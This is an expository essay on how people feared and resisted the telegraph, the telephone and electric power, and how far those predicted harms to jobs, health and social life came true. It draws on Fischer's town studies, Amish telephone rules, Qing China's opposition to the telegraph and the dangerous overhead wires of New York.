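# Resistance to electricity, the telephone and the internet: the harms people predicted and what happened

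## What people feared, and how to tell whether it happened

Critics expected the electric telegraph, the telephone, electric light and power, and the internet to bring some mixture of unemployment, illness and social decay. Samuel Morse opened his telegraph line between Washington and Baltimore in 1844, and Alexander Graham Bell demonstrated the telephone in 1876. Thomas Edison's first large power station began work in New York in 1882, and the internet entered ordinary homes and offices in the 1990s. Many critics struck, sued, lobbied for bans, or refused to have the technology at home. Economists and historians have since checked a number of these fears against census records and company archives, partly because people now cite them in arguments about artificial intelligence. Whether the fears came true varies from case to case and depends a good deal on how one interprets the critics'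 claims.

### What makes a technology general-purpose

Economists call a technology general-purpose if it spreads to most sectors, keeps improving and so keeps lowering its users' costs, and makes new products and processes easier to invent and produce. The usual definition comes from a 1995 paper by Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, label the three criteria pervasiveness, improvement and innovation spawning.

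Electricity easily meets the criteria for a general purpose technology. Jovanovic and Rousseau date the start of a technology's era from when it reaches a one per cent share in the median industry. Electric power did so in American manufacturing in about 1894, but adoption levelled off only around 1929 because factories were slow to take up electric motors. Every sector they examined electrified at roughly the same time. Computers and software reached a one per cent share in 1971 and spread less evenly, but they score higher on the other two criteria. The price of information technology fell at least a hundred times faster than the price of electricity had. The internet grew out of computers and software, and the National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) lists it beside electricity and the steam engine.

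Telecommunications are harder to classify. Jerbashian and Kochanova (2018), in *Tele-Communications 2.0*, studied whether industries that spend heavily on telecommunications had thinner profit margins, a sign of stiffer competition, in countries where more people had telephones or internet connections. In their data on 21 European countries from 1997 to 2007, the telephone's effect was strong in the late 1990s and had disappeared by about 2002, while the internet's grew from nothing. They conclude that the internet took over the telephone's general-purpose role. Clarke, Qiang and Xu (2015), in *The Internet as a general-purpose technology*, found that only internet service qualifies as a general-purpose technology in their data on firms around the world. Neither fixed-line nor mobile telephony was reliably linked to firms' performance.

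Neither study can settle how to classify the telephone when it was new. By the 1920s the American industry employed over 300,000 people and connected more than 65 million calls a day. The equipment kept improving, and home internet service first ran over telephone lines. The telephone therefore appears to meet all three criteria. The telegraph has the weakest claim, since few households used it routinely, and is included mainly because it came first.

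The boundary between general purpose technologies and others is blurred. Jovanovic and Rousseau concede that most technologies have each feature to some degree. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, prefer six features, one of which is the absence of close substitutes. Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023), in *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*, reject that one because the gas and electricity industries competed hard for the household market in the 1930s, and nobody doubts that electricity is a general purpose technology.

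A threshing machine threatens threshers, but an electric motor threatens somebody in nearly every trade. It also makes possible trades that nobody has yet imagined, so critics can see the losses well before anyone can see the gains. This breadth makes the effects hard to measure too. Cave and colleagues point out that a suitable base case is commonly missing. Once the whole country has electricity, for example, no similar country without it remains for comparison.

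### Jobs, bodies and social life

Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015), in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, find two recurring fears about what technology does to people: that machines will take their work, and that machines will degrade them morally. Adam Smith voiced the second fear in 1776, when he warned that a worker confined to a few simple operations would grow stupid. The paper also describes a third anxiety, that invention will dry up, but that is a fear of too little technology. The fear of bodily danger should be treated separately. An 1837 compilation of parliamentary evidence on British factories described accidents that stripped skin and muscle to the bone, and electricity would later bring a new kind of danger into the home.

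The predictions fall into three groups: lost jobs, bodily danger, and damage to culture or social life. Records help check the first two, since censuses list occupations and death certificates list causes of death, however imperfectly. The third is harder to check because nobody measured courtesy or neighbourliness before the telephone arrived, and people disagree about what would count as a decline in either. This group also includes most of what sociologists call moral panics, waves of public alarm that treat something new as a threat to society's values. Such alarm is often out of proportion to the evidence, though it can turn out to be justified.

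In *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016), Calestous Juma, a Harvard scholar of technology policy, argues that debates over morals, health and the environment often conceal an economic dispute. He still calls the stated concerns legitimate, and he is right to. A gas company that warns of electrocution has a financial motive, and electric shocks do kill people. The motive helps explain why the company made the claim when it did, but we need injury figures to judge whether the claim was correct.

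### Worry and resistance

Resistance means action against a technology, including sabotage such as cutting telephone wires, strikes, bans, lawsuits and refusal to use it. Worry alone, such as a letter to a newspaper saying the telephone will ruin manners, is not resistance. The economic historian Joel Mokyr draws a similar line in *The Political Economy of Technological Change* (1997). He quotes William Petty's complaint of 1679 that every man objects to a new invention at first, and calls this scepticism. He contrasts it with purposeful, self-interested resistance, which works outside the market, through politics and any body with the power to license or forbid. His definition excludes refusing to buy, but that has to be included for technologies that people met as household customers.

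Threatened workers are the best-known resisters, but they are often remembered too simply. Mokyr and colleagues find that the Luddites, the English machine-breakers of 1811 to 1816, had different aims in different counties. In Nottingham they objected more to low wages and working practices than to mechanisation. In Lancashire the machines were a convenient target in a dispute with employers. The wool-croppers of Yorkshire, a well-organised trade, were the only group that clearly set out to slow mechanisation.

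Rival firms have at least as much to lose and usually more money to fight with. According to Grist's *How do we get off fossil fuels when we've always feared change?*, ice sellers called refrigerated meat and produce "embalmed food" when mechanical refrigeration appeared in the nineteenth century. American opponents of margarine tried to keep it out of shops by obtaining laws that governed how it was taxed, labelled and sold.

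Moral and religious authorities are a different case, since a bishop or a headmaster seldom loses wages to a new device. They resist through sermons and school rules. In *Technological Inertia in Economic History* (1992), Mokyr discusses intellectuals who oppose new technology on principle alongside vested interests. The last group is users who refuse a new technology or wait to adopt it. They rarely organise and leave few records, but a household that declines a telephone directly affects the company's income.

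In *When people become innovation's greatest threats*, an interview in The Conversation, Juma says that people who resist new technology are resisting loss, whether of income, identity, worldview or power, and that perceptions drive them rather than evidence. His first claim is more convincing than his second. Mokyr argues that resistance is usually the rational behaviour of people who know their own interests. English handloom weavers who expected factories to ruin them were right, as factories wiped out their trade quite rapidly after 1815.

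### Displacement, productivity and reinstatement

Economists were arguing about machines and employment before electrical technologies existed. Sir James Steuart argued in 1767 that machinery would put people out of work only if it arrived very suddenly, and then only temporarily. David Ricardo thought machinery was generally beneficial until 1821, when he wrote that it was often very injurious to labourers. Both were discussing technological unemployment, which occurs when machines remove jobs faster than new ones appear.

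*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) sets out a way to calculate how technology affects total wages. It treats production as a set of tasks, each done by people or machines. Total wages equal the value added in production multiplied by labour's share of that value. Three forces change this total. Displacement, the loss of work when a machine takes over a task people were paid to do, reduces labour's share. Higher productivity makes goods cheaper, which raises sales and leaves customers with money to spend on other things, so value added grows. Reinstatement, the growth of new tasks for people, raises labour's share again.

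A hypothetical industry adds $1,000 of value and pays $600 of it, or 60 per cent, in wages. A machine then takes over a quarter of the paid work, and the wage share falls to 45 per cent. If the industry still adds $1,000 of value, wages fall to $450. Productivity growth alone would restore them to $600 only if value added rose by a third, to $1,333. If new tasks raised the wage share to 55 per cent, value added would need to rise by only about 9 per cent, to $1,091.

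A machine that saves its owner only a little money can be worse for workers than one that saves a lot, because it displaces just as many people and makes far less new spending possible. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's framework, automation always lowers labour's share of value added. Whether it also lowers total demand for workers depends on the size of the other two forces, which has to be measured.

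Mokyr and colleagues think the early economists missed reinstatement. Factories needed mechanics, supervisors and accountants, and new products created new sectors. A displaced weaver's child might become an engineer or a telegraph operator, but the weaver generally did not. The three forces add up wages across everyone, so they don't show what happened to the weaver.

### The worker, the occupation, the town and the economy

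In a hypothetical town of 10,000 workers, 200 work in a single trade. A machine arrives, and 160 of those 200 jobs disappear within a year. Over the next ten years, shops and offices add 160 jobs. Of the displaced workers, 30 find new jobs as good as their old ones, 70 find worse-paid jobs, and 60 stop working. Young people and newcomers take the other 60 new jobs. Whether the machine destroyed jobs depends on whether we count the town's jobs, which total the same as before, or follow the workers who lost theirs.

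| Level | Ten years later | "The machine will cost us our jobs" |
|---|---|---|
| The 160 displaced workers | 130 are out of work or earn less | True for most of them |
| The occupation | 40 jobs left out of 200, a fall of 80 per cent | True |
| The town | 10,000 people at work, as before | False |
| The whole economy | Employment unchanged, and the trade's product cheaper | False |

All four rows describe the same events. Using correct figures, an economist who looks only at the town's total will call the workers' fear mistaken, while a union secretary who looks only at the trade will call what happened a catastrophe.

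The first row still exaggerates the harm, because some of those 60 people would have stopped working anyway, through age, marriage or illness. A similar town that has not yet got the machine can show roughly how many. Suppose 35 of 160 comparable workers there stop work over the same ten years. The machine then accounts for 25 of the 60. The difference-in-differences method uses this idea, comparing the change in places that got a technology with the change in places that had not yet got it. It works only if the two sets of places would otherwise have changed alike, so careful researchers check that they were changing alike before the technology arrived.

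American cities went through something close to the invented town's experience when telephone companies replaced operators with dial equipment. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, found that operator jobs, which made up about 2 per cent of young women's employment, fell by 50 to 80 per cent after a city converted. Employment among later cohorts of young women held up, but women already working as operators did worse than comparable women elsewhere. Import competition has also affected places and people differently. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Places versus People*, studied American communities exposed to it and found that jobs outside manufacturing eventually more than replaced those lost. Young adults and immigrants took nearly all the new jobs, and the original workers never fully recovered their earnings.

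How long gains take to arrive matters as much as how large they are. Mokyr and colleagues cite an estimate that English wages rose by under 30 per cent between the 1780s and the mid-1850s. They add that, by many estimates, pay took longer than an average working life to catch up with productivity. A comparison of 1780 with 1900 would show enormous gains but miss the people who spent their entire adult lives waiting for them. The same thing happens in the invented town, where after forty years the displaced workers have retired or died and the census shows no trace of them.

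### Five verdicts

A prediction *came true* if the harm reached the level the critic had in mind within a reasonable time, and evidence connects it to the technology. It *did not come true* if someone looked properly and found no such harm. Forecasts that include a date are easier to check. In 1995 the writer Jeremy Rifkin cited a union leader's prediction that within thirty years 2 per cent of the world's labour force could produce all the goods the world needed. When that period ended in 2025, hundreds of millions of people still worked on farms and in factories.

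Many predictions *came true for some people or for a time*. This verdict is useful only if it specifies the people and the period, such as handloom weavers after 1815 or the 130 people in the invented town, because otherwise it would fit almost any prediction.

The verdict that a harm was *averted by action* needs the most scrutiny. If people feared a danger, passed a law, and the danger never came, the law may have worked or the fear may have been groundless. Telling these apart requires evidence that the harm occurred in places that did not act, or before anyone acted. Even resistance that slowed a technology may not have prevented the harm people feared. The Swing riots of 1830 to 1832, in which English farm labourers attacked threshing machines, were among the few protests that slowed mechanisation, but that alone does not show that the labourers kept their work or their wages.

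Some predictions cannot be tested because there is no base case for comparison, as Cave and colleagues warn, or because nobody measured the outcome in time. Measurement could never settle other claims, such as the South Carolina planter Henry William Ravenel's lament that mankind was no better than before, despite the century's improvements in manufactures.

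## The telegraph and the telephone: fears for nerves, manners and community, 1844 to 1940

### News by wire

Most people first met the telegraph through their newspaper, so many early complaints concerned news. In August 1858 Cyrus Field's company finished the first cable under the Atlantic, between Ireland and Newfoundland, and New York celebrated. On 19 August the New York Times printed the phrase "superficial, sudden, unsifted, too fast for the truth" about news by telegraph, as quoted in Using Data's *Too fast for the truth*. Another writer that year, whose article Pessimists Archive has reprinted, asked whether the land telegraph had ever done any good, and why New Yorkers should care whether they heard on Tuesday or on Wednesday that one man had smashed another's nose in Congress on Monday. The writer also doubted that cotton speculators made or lost more money by learning prices in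 five minutes instead of five days.

The complaint about truth was partly fair for that cable, which worked for only three weeks, according to the Whitman Archive. By 17 September the Wilmington Journal, a North Carolina newspaper, was reporting that no messages had come through since the big fuss in New York and that the earlier ones were "mainly guessed at". The cause was a bad cable, though, and had little to do with speed. A durable cable opened in 1866, and cotton prices in New York and Liverpool then moved much closer together, so the writer who thought fast prices made no difference to the cotton trade was wrong. Whether fast news is generally less accurate than slow news is harder to judge, because nobody counted the errors in newspapers before and after the wires arrived. Plenty of false reports had already travelled by ship and by post.

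### Nervous exhaustion

George Beard, a New York doctor, turned unease about the pace of life into a diagnosis, which he called nervousness or neurasthenia. He thought it came from a shortage of "nerve-force", the energy he supposed the nervous system ran on. According to the Oskar Diethelm Library, which holds material on the history of psychiatry, Beard blamed the shortage on excessive intellectual effort and overexposure to modern civilisation, and expected it to cause bodily complaints such as dyspepsia and sick headache.

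In *American Nervousness* (1881), George Beard traced neurasthenia to five things that set modern civilisation apart from ancient: steam engines, newspapers and magazines, the telegraph, science, and women's intellectual work. He included the telegraph because merchants who had once waited weeks for news of prices now had to worry about them all day. He argued that the Greeks and Romans had civilisation without these five things and were not nervous, and that Greek did not even have a word for nervousness. The last point is weak, because English had no word for neurasthenia either until nineteenth-century doctors coined one.

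Beard's theory seems hard to test as he stated it. No instrument measures nerve force, so a doctor could only infer a shortage from the symptoms, and Beard's list of symptoms was very long. It included neuralgia, nervous dyspepsia, early decay of the teeth and premature baldness, and a reviewer in The Spectator of 17 September 1881 was startled to find the "unprecedented beauty of American women" among the signs as well. If both bad teeth and beauty counted as signs, almost any American could be diagnosed. Beard also made civilisation the one constant factor, without which there could be little or no nervousness, so he could count both nervous people in modern countries and calm people in ancient ones as support.

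A difference-in-differences study could in principle test a narrower version of the claim, that headaches or indigestion became more common in towns soon after the telegraph reached them. But no one recorded such complaints systematically in the 1840s, and the telegraph tended to arrive along with the railway and the daily paper, two more of Beard's five causes. His prediction therefore cannot be tested. American doctors gradually stopped making the diagnosis in the twentieth century, while telegrams and telephone calls multiplied. That does not refute Beard, since people may have gone on feeling the same exhaustion under other names.

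### Opposition to the wires in China

During the 1860s the Qing government repeatedly turned down requests from foreign governments and merchants to build telegraph lines in China. Officials feared that foreigners would control the country's communications and use the lines as a reason to push inland. Many ordinary people believed that the poles disturbed graves and upset feng shui, the arrangement of the landscape on which they thought a family's fortunes depended. In 1865 villagers near Shanghai pulled down a line that a British merchant had put up without permission.

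When Japan landed troops on Taiwan in 1874, the Chinese court had no fast way to send orders to the coast, and officials who had resisted the telegraph began to ask for it. The statesman Li Hongzhang opened a short military line near Tianjin in 1879, and a line from Tianjin to Shanghai followed in 1881, under Chinese management. Li and his colleagues had dropped the ban but still feared foreign control. That fear was reasonable, and they responded to it by running the inland network themselves, although foreign companies still owned the undersea cables. This harm can fairly be described as partly averted by their action. The predicted harm to graves and fortune cannot be tested.

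In Giovanni Verga's 1881 novel *I Malavoglia*, set in a Sicilian fishing village, the richest man in the village says it no longer rains because the telegraph wire sucks up the rain and carries it off, and he cites the pharmacist as his authority. Telegraph wires have no effect on rainfall. Shells and Pebbles' *Wired Fears* treats the scene as a fair guide to what villagers thought, since Verga belonged to a literary movement that aimed to record the speech of the poor accurately. However, a novel cannot show how many people believed this.

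### What people feared from the telephone

The telephone was inside the home, and complaints about it were more personal. Some were about health. *The Victorians had the Same Concerns about Technology as We Do*, from Diseases of Modern Life, mentions a belief in the later nineteenth century that the telephone would cause deafness. Rayman's round-up of early opinion describes another theory, that the lines carried germs to everyone who used a receiver. Wires cannot carry germs, and the telephone did not cause widespread deafness.

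Eavesdropping was a much better founded worry. People without a telephone at home called from the general store, where anyone could listen. Operators could overhear the calls they connected. In the country, several households usually shared a "party line", so a neighbour could hear a call by lifting the receiver. In the summer of 1906, readers of the New Holland Clarion, a village paper in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, wrote in to complain about neighbours who listened in, flirted or swore on the line. Umble (2003), in *Sinful Network or Divine Service*, adds that local directories often printed rules to curb this. The fear was justified for as long as people shared lines and talked through operators. Dial equipment later took the operator out of most calls, and private lines stopped neighbours from listening in, but wiretapping continued.

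The predicted intrusion also happened, and it has lasted longer. One professor complained that neighbours could now "turn our leisure into a series of interruptions" (quoted from Fischer's history of the telephone in Rourke 2009, *Why Social Media Is Like The Telephone Circa 1915*). A columnist who signed himself "Y.Y." made the same complaint in *Telephone Boost* (New Statesman, 1932). He observed that people who would think it rude to call at your house after breakfast would ring you then without a qualm, and so would people selling vacuum cleaners. But the telephone also prevents some interruptions, because a relative can ring instead of turning up unannounced. Elon University's *1870s – 1940s: Telephone*, which draws on an early survey of such forecasts, lists this among the ways the telephone gave people more privacy, along with letting them discuss something without putting it in writing.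 Both effects are real, and nobody has compared them.

The most general fear was for home life and friendship. In 1926 the adult education committee of the Knights of Columbus, a Catholic men's society, chose the topic "Do modern inventions help or mar character and health?" Its questions included whether the telephone made men more active or more lazy, and whether it broke up home life and the old practice of visiting friends. The committee left the answers open, so the questions show only that it thought the subject worth discussing, although later writers often quote them as proof of alarm.

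Very few people acted on such worries. Users who organised against telephone companies mostly had other grievances, often price. In Rochester, New York, subscribers stopped using their telephones for about eighteen months from late 1886 because the company planned to charge them by the call. One telephone manager called the public protest over city exchanges "telephomania", and *Telephomania* (2014) describes considerable tension around those exchanges in the industry's early decades.

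### The companies and idle chatter

For about half a century telephone companies, like the critics, disapproved of gossip on the telephone. Claude Fischer, a sociologist at the University of California, Berkeley, told WNYC that the companies printed notices in their directories telling customers to be quick and get off the line. In 1909 one manager surveyed his exchange and found that 30 per cent of calls were "idle gossip", lasting seven and a half minutes on average, according to Smithsonian Magazine. At that rate, gossip took up nearly four hours of line time in every hundred calls. Where subscribers paid a flat monthly rate, the company earned nothing extra for those hours.

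Telephone companies wanted to sell the telephone as a business tool. In a 1909 advertisement, Bell boasted that it had had to invent the telephone's business uses and then persuade people that they were uses. The first household uses in the advertisements were practical, such as ordering groceries or telling one's wife about working late. A 1910 advertisement recommended the telephone for arranging holiday celebrations but did not mention calling to wish someone a happy holiday.

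Telephone advertising changed in the 1920s. In 1923 Southwestern Bell announced that it was selling "something more vital than distance, speed or accuracy", and built its campaign on the slogan "Your Voice is You". It wanted subscribers to think of the telephone whenever they thought of distant friends or relatives. By 1937 AT&T, the parent company of the Bell System, was telling the public that friendship's path often followed the telephone wire.

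Fischer gives two reasons for the change. The first is that cars were spreading much faster than telephones in the 1920s, and people bought cars largely for pleasure, which suggested that pleasure might sell telephones too. The second, to which he gives more weight, is a change of managers. The older ones had come from the telegraph business, where messages were short and had a purpose, while their successors came from marketing and journalism. One of the newcomers told a private conference that suppressing conversation had been a mistake, and compared it to the car industry asking customers not to drive on Sundays. Arthur Page, a magazine editor who joined AT&T in 1927, was one of the newcomers. In his *Speech to the Bell Telephone System's Publicity Conference* (1927), he said he had been there so briefly that he was mainly an observer.

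Fischer (1990) concludes that users alone made the telephone a means of socializing, against the wishes of the people who sold it. The Bell System's national advertising supports that conclusion, but it is too strong for the countryside. The Lancaster County newspapers that Umble read, up to 1914, carried advertisements that showed women inviting each other over by telephone and praised the pleasure of "a telephone visit to relatives or friends". Up to fourteen companies were competing for farm households there, and some of them evidently recognized the appeal of social calls, which Bell's managers in the cities took another decade to accept.

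When the Knights of Columbus asked whether the telephone was destroying visiting, its makers had only recently begun to recommend it as a way of visiting. The sociologist Charles Horton Cooley expected the telephone to weaken local ties in favour of national ones. Admirers praised it for the same effect. One writer, reprinted by NC ANCHOR, was pleased that villages that had once supplied nearly all their own needs were now in continuous touch with each other and with the nearest city.

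### Fischer's towns

Fischer's *America Calling* (1992), which covers the years up to 1940, remains the most thorough attempt to check whether the social predictions about the telephone came true. Fischer and a large team of assistants ran five studies in parallel, according to a reader's summary, *Claude Fischer's America Calling* (2013). One examined how companies marketed the telephone, particularly to farmers and working-class customers. Another used national statistics to see where people subscribed and whether class mattered. The team also wrote histories of three towns near San Francisco, analysed which households there had telephones, and interviewed 35 elderly residents.

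The national work drew on records including a cost-of-living survey from 1918 and 1919 and a 1924 study of Iowa farmers. Fischer used regression analysis, which estimates how closely one factor, such as income, is associated with having a telephone when other factors stay the same. Whether people subscribed depended heavily on class and place. By 1940 most middle-class families had a telephone, but only about 37 per cent of all American households did, down from a peak of just over 40 per cent at the end of the 1920s. Many Americans therefore lived through the whole period of worry about the telephone without having one at home.

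The three towns were Antioch, a small industrial town on the San Joaquin River; Palo Alto, beside Stanford University; and San Rafael, the seat of Marin County. For each household, Fischer looked at the main earner's occupation, the number of adult women and the distance from the centre of town. The number of women mattered because women took up the telephone for social purposes more than men did, regardless of what advertisements recommended.

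To test the fear for community, Fischer needed signs of local attachment between 1890 and 1940, long before anyone ran surveys on the subject. He used surviving local sources, including newspaper advertisements and voting records. If the telephone was drawing people's lives out of town, merchants in other places should have bought a growing share of the advertising space, and residents should have lost interest in town elections faster than in national ones. Neither measure captures friendship directly, but both come from the right years, and the advertisements were not placed with his study in mind.

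Fischer found that local life carried on, and in some ways grew closer, rather than collapsing as critics had expected. People used the telephone mainly to talk to those they already knew. It made events easier to organise, so they organised more of them and seem to have seen more of each other as a result. He concluded that Americans "used it to more vigorously pursue their characteristic ways of life". The best available evidence suggests that the telephone did not end visiting.

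That verdict deserves only moderate confidence. Reed (2000), in *Book Review*, admired the mixture of methods but called the sampling questionable, because Fischer had used certain documents selectively. Three towns within reach of San Francisco can't represent Alabama or Brooklyn. The people he interviewed, if they were elderly in the 1980s, had grown up with the telephone and could hardly compare life before and after it. The car arrived in the same decades and changed visiting at least as much, so either could have caused a rise in sociability. Fischer could compare towns and households that had more telephones with those that had fewer, but he couldn't observe how California would have developed without them.

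The reader who summarised the book found it strange that Fischer thought the telephone had left American culture largely unchanged, when his own evidence showed people meeting more often and at a faster pace. The objection is fair, but the critics of the 1920s had predicted a decline in social life, and any increase counts against them. Fischer could not test the question about home life in the same way, because families leave less evidence than towns do.

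Fischer was just as sceptical of the telephone's admirers. They had long claimed that skyscrapers would be impossible without it, because messengers would have filled all the lifts. In *The Call of the Future*, Vanderbilt recounts Fischer's complaint that people had repeated this for more than eighty years without seriously examining it.

### Farmers who gave up the telephone

Many American farmers who had a telephone did not keep it, although both sides had assumed it was irresistible. Fischer's article *Technology's Retreat* (1987) reports that one million fewer American farms had telephones in 1940 than in 1920, and that at least a third of the farm homes that had once had a telephone lost it. University of Michigan researchers cite figures showing that the share of farms with telephones fell from 39 per cent to 25 per cent. The United States had about 6.4 million farms in 1920 and 6.1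 million in 1940, so these percentages imply a fall from roughly 2.5 million farm telephones to 1.5 million, which is consistent with Fischer's figure.

Farm telephone service fell sharply even where it had been most common. In Indiana, two-thirds of farmhouses had service in 1920 but 45 per cent did in 1940, according to Indiana Public Media's *Tin Cans Strung Across The Cornfield* (2013). By 1948 the share had returned to 66 per cent.

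Part of the reason lies in how farmers had got their telephones. The Bell companies concentrated on cities until competition forced them into the countryside, so farmers built much of the rural network themselves. They strung wire between fence posts to link four to six neighbours, and some used the middle strand of a barbed-wire fence. A village newspaper of 1898 described such systems running for eight or ten miles and praised them for relieving the loneliness of farm life. The lines were cheap to put up but needed constant repair. By the 1930s much of the equipment from before the First World War was wearing out, and farm families in the Depression had little money to replace it. The car also offered another way to reach the neighbours and the market. In *Social Aspects of Communication Development*, a lecture given in Boston in January 1932, Arthur Page said that the company should extend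 its network only as fast as public use would justify.

Moral objections played no visible part in this. The farmers decided that the telephone was not worth its price in a bad decade, and many went back to it when they had money again. Their households might have made a good test of the fear that the telephone would reduce visiting, since a third of them lost it within twenty years. Nobody seems to have asked whether they then saw more of their neighbours, though the spread of the car would have made the answer hard to interpret.

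### The Amish telephone rules

The Old Order Amish and Mennonites of Lancaster County chose to give up some or all use of the telephone. Both groups descend from the Anabaptists, a sixteenth-century Protestant movement, and both kept plain dress, a German dialect and the horse and buggy. They valued *Gelassenheit*, or yielding to God, the church and other people. Each congregation had an *Ordnung*, an agreed code of conduct that members promised to follow for life, on pain of excommunication.

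Telephones reached the county in 1879 and its farms around the turn of the century. Many Old Order families liked them, and several Mennonites, one of them Old Order, sat on the board of a local telephone company founded in 1902. Others were appalled. A tract that circulated in the district described the telephone as handy "for people to know everything quickly", but called it a sinful network because such knowledge was worldly. Umble also records that an elderly Mennonite father saw the lines and scolded, "There goes the devil's wires."

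Old Order Mennonites argued about the telephone from 1905 to 1907. Their bishop, Jonas Martin, preached against owning one, and in August 1905 he ruled that members must not hold shares in telephone companies, though he did not order them to remove their telephones. In 1907 the oldest and most conservative deacon in his district begged him not to split the church, and Martin gave way. He banned telephones for clergy but let lay members use and pay for them. According to Invention & Technology's *Shunning The Telephone*, Mennonite groups in Ohio and Indiana suffered a major division, while those in Ontario limited telephones to businesses.

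The Amish quarrel over the telephone in 1909 and 1910 split the church. In one of the few written accounts, an Old Order man recalled that two women were talking on a party line about a third, who was listening on her own receiver. When the matter came before the church, the bishops and ministers decided that if people were going to use telephones like that, they had better not have them. Some families put theirs away, but others refused, and the church lost about a fifth of its members. The leaders also thought the telephone unnecessary, and they said it tied people to outsiders and encouraged individualism and pride.

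Accounts differ on how much the telephone caused the split. The Old Order Amish remember it as a principal issue, though the man who told the story supposed that there were "some more". The group that left, later known as the Beachy Amish, say they did so mainly because they would not practise strict shunning, the avoidance of people the church had expelled. The telephone probably gave the two sides of an existing quarrel something concrete to argue about. But the harm the bishops complained of had certainly occurred. It came from eavesdropping, which readers of the New Holland Clarion had also been writing in about.

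The Amish then made an exception. The historian Steven Nolt explains in *You hold the whole world in your hand* (2015) that telephones were obviously useful in some cases, so families put up shared booths at the ends of farm lanes or along fence rows. The rule let people use a telephone but not have their own at home. Similarly, the Amish may hire a car with a driver but not own one. A person who has to walk down the lane to a shared telephone can call the doctor, but is unlikely to gossip for an hour and cannot hear a neighbour's call from the kitchen. The home also stays free of ringing, which matters to people who hold their worship, weddings and funerals there.

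Church districts, not a central body, made such rules and still do. A district has some sixteen to twenty households, by Nolt's account of current practice. Twice a year, before communion, the members go over the Ordnung, and baptised men and women have equal votes. A bishop controls the agenda and can delay a change, but he cannot decide alone, and whoever wants a change always has to justify it. Much of the change happens between meetings. A district may reaffirm the ban on telephones in the house but not specify how far away the shared one must be, and over the years business owners have moved theirs closer to their shops. Some still advertise a half-hour in the early morning as the best time to call, because they are standing by the outdoor telephone then.

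The very conservative Swartzentruber Amish in upstate New York refuse to speak into a telephone, so they ask outsiders to make calls for them. But the general Amish compromise, which has lasted for more than a century, is to share telephones and keep them out of the home. LancasterHistory, Lancaster County's historical society, describes community telephones in a barn or in a shanty at the end of a lane.

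The Amish still visit one another and their communities have grown, but the telephone rule can't explain all of that, because they also worship at home, farm or work near their families and marry within the church. No otherwise identical Amish settlement allowed telephones in the house for comparison. The Beachy Amish come closest, but they later accepted tractors, electricity and cars as well, so any difference between the two groups has several possible causes. Old Order leaders regard the Beachys as an example of what happens when a church lets worldliness creep in. The case shows that a community could refuse one use of the telephone and keep another, though doing so lost it a fifth of its members in 1910.

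### Checking the early forecasts

Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, collected forecasts people had made about the telephone and compared them with what followed. MIT held seminars for the telephone's centenary in 1976, and Pool published the full assessment, *Forecasting the Telephone*, in 1983.

The forecasts Pool gathered contradicted each other. People predicted that the telephone would help criminals and that it would defeat crime. They also expected it both to spread people out of the cities and to pack them into tall offices. Pool came to see the telephone's effects as inherently dual, and wrote that this made them hard to pin down and helped explain why scholars had written so little about them.

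Forecasts about particular uses of the telephone were generally accurate. It became a standard tool for doctors, journalists, the police and fire brigades, and it created new jobs, including many for operators. The grandest hopes for it were largely unfulfilled.

| Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Kate Field, journalist, 1878 | Two people hundreds of miles apart will see each other as they talk | True, but video calls took more than a century to become ordinary |
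| William Preece, British Post Office, 1878 | Britain needs the telephone less than America, because it has plenty of messenger boys | Britain was slower to adopt it, then did so anyway |
| John J. Carty, telephone engineer, 1891 | Speech without wires, limited in theory only by the curve of the earth | True, and relays later carried it past the horizon |
| John J. Carty, undated | A world telephone system will require a common language and bring peace | The system exists, without the language or the peace |
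| S. C. Gilfillan, 1912 | Households will have a "home theatre" by 1930 | Television did this about twenty years late |

Carty was right about the engineering but wrong about humanity, which fits Pool's explanation that the best predictions came from people who knew what the equipment could do and also worked out who would pay for it. The standard example is Bell's 1878 letter to the organisers of a telephone company in London. When most telephones joined only two points, he described cables running through a city, with branch wires to houses, shops and factories, and a central office that could connect any of them. Journalists and reformers predicted that the telephone would defeat crime, but the system's developers and experts in law enforcement did not.

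Preece complicates the lesson because he also reasoned from the market. Messengers were cheap in Britain in 1878 and telephones worked poorly, so his conclusion was sensible for that year, but he wrongly assumed that neither would change. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* points out that many people expected the telephone to carry concerts and news to a silent audience. They were right about the use, and a Budapest service called the Telephone Herald did read bulletins to subscribers in their homes, but radio later did the job better.

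Bell and the managers who followed him, who forecast well, had another advantage over outsiders because they could spend money to make their forecasts come true. It is easier to predict a national network if you are going to build it. Their forecasts were also about wires, prices and customers. Pool complained that historians, social scientists and journalists had produced very few significant forecasts or analyses of the telephone's social effects.

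## Fear of electric current and electric light, 1880 to 1930

### The wires over New York

The telephone rarely injured anyone, but the wires that fed electric street lamps could kill. New York got its first electric street lamps in 1880, when the Brush Electric Light Company opened a generating station on West 25th Street. They were arc lamps, which make a harsh white light by passing current across a gap between two carbon rods. A circuit might feed forty lamps in a row at 50 volts each, so the wire carried about 2,000 volts. By 1886 more than 1,500 arc lamps lit the streets, according to a City University of New York history site. Edison had buried the low-voltage wires of his own network downtown. His competitors hung theirs on poles, which cost far less, and rival companies seldom shared a pole. Telegraph, telephone, fire-alarm and stock-ticker wires also ran overhead.

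A telegraph wire normally carries too little current to hurt anyone. But if it sagged onto a lighting wire with worn insulation, it could carry the lighting current to people nowhere near a lamp. The Ann Arbor Register's *The Deadly Wires* (November 1889) describes a horse on Fourth Avenue that stepped on a fallen telephone wire and burned to death. The wagon driver and a police sergeant also got shocks. Even "underwriters' wire", which met the fire insurers' requirements, was little better, and men in the trade called it "undertaker's wire". In a June 1888 letter to the New York Post, the electrical engineer Harold P Brown explained that its paint dried out within a few months and that its covering hardly insulated at all in the rain.

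The state legislature had already passed a law in 1884 ordering every large city to put its wires underground by 1 November 1885. Nobody could meet that date because there were no conduits to put the wires in. An 1885 act appointed commissioners to arrange the building of conduits, which people called subways. An 1887 act created a Board of Electrical Control and gave companies ninety days to move their wires once a subway was ready.

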